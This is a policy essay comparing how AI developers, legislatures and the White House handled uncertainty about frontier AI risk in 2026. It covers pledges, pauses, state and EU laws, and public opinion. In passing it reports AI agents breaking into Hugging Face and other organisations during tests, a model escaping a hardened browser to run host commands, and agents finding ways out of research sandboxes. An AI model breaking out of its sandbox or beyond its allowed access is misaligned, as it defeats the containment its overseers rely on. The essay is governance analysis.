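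The Statement puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence, but it leaves developers free to build anything short of that, including the frontier systems that alarmed people in 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. His description is fair if somebody could eventually meet the requirement, which depends on what "consensus" means in the Statement.

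The Statement doesn't specify which scientists have to agree, how many of them, or how small the danger has to be. If nine in ten AI researchers had to put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, the 2023 survey of researchers would have fallen short, since the median answer was 5% and at least half of the respondents were therefore above the limit. If only half had to put it below 10%, the same survey would have shown consensus. The choice of scientists matters too, since those who know most about safety research tend to be more worried, and those most familiar with the newest systems work for the companies that built them.

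The words "will be done" make the condition harder to meet than it appears. A computer scientist might believe that a safe method exists but doubt that every company would use it. She would then have to withhold her agreement because of how she expects people to behave, which is outside her expertise.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a formal body for establishing what climate scientists agree on. It published its first report in 1990 but did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021. Governments could act on its weaker findings in the meantime. Under the Statement, by contrast, a slow consensus would prolong the prohibition.

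Signatories also seem to want different things. Bengio says scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much stricter standard than "safely and controllably". The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari call superintelligence unnecessary, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore also calls building it immoral. Proof of safety would presumably not change Moore's mind, so some signatories of the conditional prohibition may want a permanent one.

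Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the Statement doesn't explain how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be difficult. The Center for AI Safety also reports a reply from the blogger Scott Alexander and others that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Biologists did roughly this after their 1974 letter, which led to the Asilomar safeguards. But that letter named two kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognise beforehand. With AI, an inspector may not be able to tell whether a system will outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks until someone has built it. Alexander's reply defends the Statement as a petition, but Ball's objection would still apply to a law that copied the Statement's wording.

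Two American bills, described in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, are more specific. The legislation, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. The pause would end once a federal review process was running, even without a finding that AI is safe. The legislation would also ban superintelligence outright, and only another act of Congress could lift that ban, whatever scientists had learned by then. Both bills were still in committee when Landes wrote, after the November 2026 elections.

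### Promises with conditions attached

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model turns out to have a stated ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help, or else delay the release. Developers can continue their work until a model has the dangerous ability, and people who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on the promise.

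OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It rates a model "High" if the model could make existing ways of causing severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Critical models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

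OpenAI acts before it is sure that a model has reached a given capability level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

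The burden of proof in deciding whether to add safeguards is therefore on whoever thinks the model is harmless. But confirming the danger didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the model. The company wrote the test, ran it and judged the result itself, concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

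The evidence it published is informative but leaves room for doubt. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might still have caught the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts, because even if Astra did not try to break in during 30 attempts, its true rate could still be about 10%.

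OpenAI can also change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company also wanted rules that covered training more fully, with good reason, since the incidents of 2026 had shown that a model could do harm while still in training. But a developer that can rewrite its rules as soon as they start to constrain it can weaken them as easily as strengthen them. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

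### Anthropic gives up a pledge

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

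The argument is sound but incomplete, and it resembles the regulator's worry about a foreign rival. If every developer adopted the same rule, it's possible that none would ever pause. Suppose four companies are within three months of each other, and each will pause only if it is at least six months ahead. None of them will pause, even if all four think the danger is severe and would prefer a joint pause to a race.

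The old pledge also depended on whether the safeguards matched the model, which outsiders could at least try to check. The new one depends partly on Anthropic's view of its competitors, whose best systems may be secret.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a slowdown, but they wanted one to be possible if people later decided they needed it.

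### The pauses of 2026

The two companies did pause in 2026, despite the competition. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

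A research model then got limited internet access in September through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

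Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by the end of August the company had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. No incident prompted its next delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, would continue smaller experiments, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

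Judged by the value of information, at least OpenAI's pause was useful, because 11 days of searching turned up flaws nobody had known about. These pauses were much shorter and narrower than the pause "until proven safe" that pollsters ask about, and each developer decided when it had done enough.

Anthropic also showed that a company can pause without a pledge. It gave up its pledge in February but still delayed its flagship in November. A pledge is useful for a separate reason, which is that it lets outsiders tell when a pause is due and complain if it doesn't happen.

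The heads of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In his November essay, Amodei argued that voluntary action is not enough and that only a law could make everyone comply. He proposed risk assessments before each new training run, compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and a regulator with the power to block a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists two more of Amodei's principles: a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to control the pace of all frontier AI development.

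Anthropic would gain from a law that also bound its rivals, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. That is a reason to check the details of his plan, but it doesn't refute the argument, because all four companies in the example above would need such a law to get the joint pause they prefer.

### Laws that ask for information

Governments that have legislated on frontier AI have mostly required developers to disclose what they know. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has the burden of proof. Providers of models covered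 by the presumption must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

A provider can release a model without the Commission's prior approval. But the Commission can demand information, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Of the laws described here, this one sets out most clearly how a regulator can restrict a model after finding a risk.

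California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their findings before releasing a new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The penalty for each violation can reach $1 million.

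SB 53 turns a company's if-then commitments into legal duties, but it lets the company write them. A developer that substantially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It can drop a promise without breaking the law, as long as it does so openly. The law may give lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises, because the state can now enforce specific ones.

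New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed would also have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois's law, SB 315, adds independent audits, which can find problems that a company doesn't report because it hasn't noticed them or won't admit them.

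Under all three state laws, developers may train and release models while the doubt remains. The laws can lead to stricter rules only if someone acts on the reports, because no number of incidents automatically triggers any action. California will publish a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, and state officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions.

The federal government may end this experiment with state AI laws early. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that a year later the main attempts to override them were still executive actions with no statute to support them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency,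 audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to keep stricter state laws and override only the weaker ones.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel where Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", and argued that different states can test different approaches. Such testing works for reporting rules, since officials can see which state's reports are useful, but it works less well for catastrophic risks, because an escaped system would not stay within one state. Even Fiefia would leave those risks to the federal government.

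### Building the power to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to act on the reports they collect. Besides the testing and disclosure measures already described, their "Radical Optionality" proposal includes security standards to stop thieves from copying a model's files, channels for sharing findings with allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. If Congress writes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations into a law and developers later get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, the law will miss the systems it was meant to cover until Congress amends it.

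Winter and Bullock's case for preparing early depends mainly on how long preparation takes. If a government needs four years to hire experts, build secure laboratories and learn to test models, and it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will be ready four years too late. Winter and Bullock also assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and someone who disagrees may see preparation as a poor substitute for stopping AI development now.

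They also argue that, with so much at stake, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. This argument is too broad. If the stakes outweigh every other consideration, it could also justify a pause or a ban, since either might slightly improve the odds. Their better argument is that preparation takes few resources and both sides would want it.

The proposal doesn't settle when governments should use their new powers. Winter and Bullock would have them regulate once the need becomes clear, but the regulator's two advisers would disagree about when that was. A legislature could add triggers to the plan in advance, such as an escape that the developer failed to detect for a week. Without them, officials would have better information but would still need to resolve the original argument.

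### Carrying on

The Trump administration has rejected any government-imposed slowdown. In Transformer's report on the Statement's launch, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismisses "existential risk", and the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering". A year later, after the break-ins by AI agents and the developers' warnings, Trump still promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

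He did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor would check that these controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee them. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

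Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are operating "as intended". A company with undemanding controls could easily pass, so passing would not show that a model is safe.

The accord has become somewhat more concrete since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves, but not what would justify doing so.

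The administration's main argument for carrying on is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, China will build the most powerful systems first and gain a military and economic advantage that may last. On this view, the world would still face much the same risk from AI, and the United States would have less influence over what followed.

The strength of this argument depends on the restriction. Suppose the American lead is nine months. An 11-day pause would use up about 4% of it, and a six-week delay about a sixth. A two-year halt would erase it unless China halted too. The argument is therefore strong against a long halt by one country but weak against short pauses. It hardly applies to incident reports, which need not delay a training run.

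Whether racing helps also depends on the danger. Getting there first may help if the worry is that China's government would misuse a powerful system. But if the worry is that nobody can control such a system, an American one is no better, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. An official who fears both has to decide which is more likely, so she still faces the uncertainty that the argument for racing seemed to avoid.

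The administration has not always protected the lead either. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China. A government chiefly concerned with the lead would probably limit chip sales first, because that would preserve the lead without making American developers hurry.

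### When may a government depart from public opinion?

Governments, especially the US government, have restrained AI less than most poll respondents say they want. The accord contains no pause, although 64% of Americans supported one in 2025, and its promises are voluntary, while 73% supported "heavily regulated" development. The EU's law is closer to what people ask for, but it doesn't make developers wait for proof either.

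Elections may narrow the gap. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). However, the poll question did not separate AI from data centres. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against data centres, which Landes attributes mostly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those votes may not reflect views about superintelligence.

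A government can have good reasons not to follow the polls, one of which is that they don't point to a single policy. More than a quarter of respondents supported both an immediate pause and the light rules that apply to software, and no law can do both. In the seven-country experiment, people only mildly preferred safety laws to innovation laws and seemed ready to accept either. Officials who choose a testing regime over a pause may be interpreting public opinion rather than defying it.

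Officials may also know more than the public. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgement to their opinion. His argument is most persuasive when the representative has information that voters lack, such as intelligence about a foreign laboratory. It is less persuasive when the question is how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger, because voters have as good a claim as anyone to decide that.

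The public can be less cautious than policymakers and turn out to be right. Americans protested against the proposed saccharin ban, and later research supported them.

Polls leave out some of the people a decision affects. A pause in one country might delay a treatment for patients in another, and a catastrophe would harm children too young to vote and people not yet born. Counting them could justify either less or more caution than voters want. Rights can matter too. Even with majority support, a government should hesitate to imprison researchers for work whose danger is disputed, and a court might stop it from doing so.

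A government may also be unable to deliver what people want. Many supporters of a pause presumably imagine one that everyone observes, and no country can provide that alone. This justifies a government in refusing to pause alone, but it also gives that government a duty to seek an agreement with its rivals, since an agreement could give voters the pause they asked for.

An official who simply finds regulation inconvenient can also cite any of these reasons. The question that would have exposed the tobacco companies applies here too. An administration that refuses to slow down because of China should be able to say what it would do if China agreed to slow down, and how it would check that China had complied. If no agreement or evidence would change the administration's position, China is not its real reason.

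The table sets out each choice as it stood in early December 2026.

| Choice | Who must prove what | What developers may do while doubt remains | What would change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (a petition) | Those who would build superintelligence must convince most scientists and the public | Build anything short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus, which it doesn't define, and strong public support |
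| Sanders and Casar bills (in committee) | Developers must satisfy a new review process | Train only below 10²⁵ operations until the process exists | For the pause, a working review process; for the superintelligence ban, a new act of Congress |
| OpenAI's levels (voluntary, under revision) | OpenAI must rule out a dangerous ability or add safeguards, and judges both itself | Continue with safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | Test results, incidents or OpenAI's own rewriting |
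| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 (voluntary) | Anthropic assesses its own risks | Continue even without adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead | Anthropic's view of the risks and of its competitors |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks | Train and release | A finding of serious risk, after which the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
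| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers must disclose their precautions and incidents; Illinois adds outside audits | Train and release | New legislation, perhaps prompted by the reports |
| Radical Optionality (a proposal) | Developers must inform the government, which learns to test models | Train and release | Officials' judgement that regulation has become necessary |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies show auditors that their controls work as intended | Train and release | Nothing specified, though the text allows for later laws |
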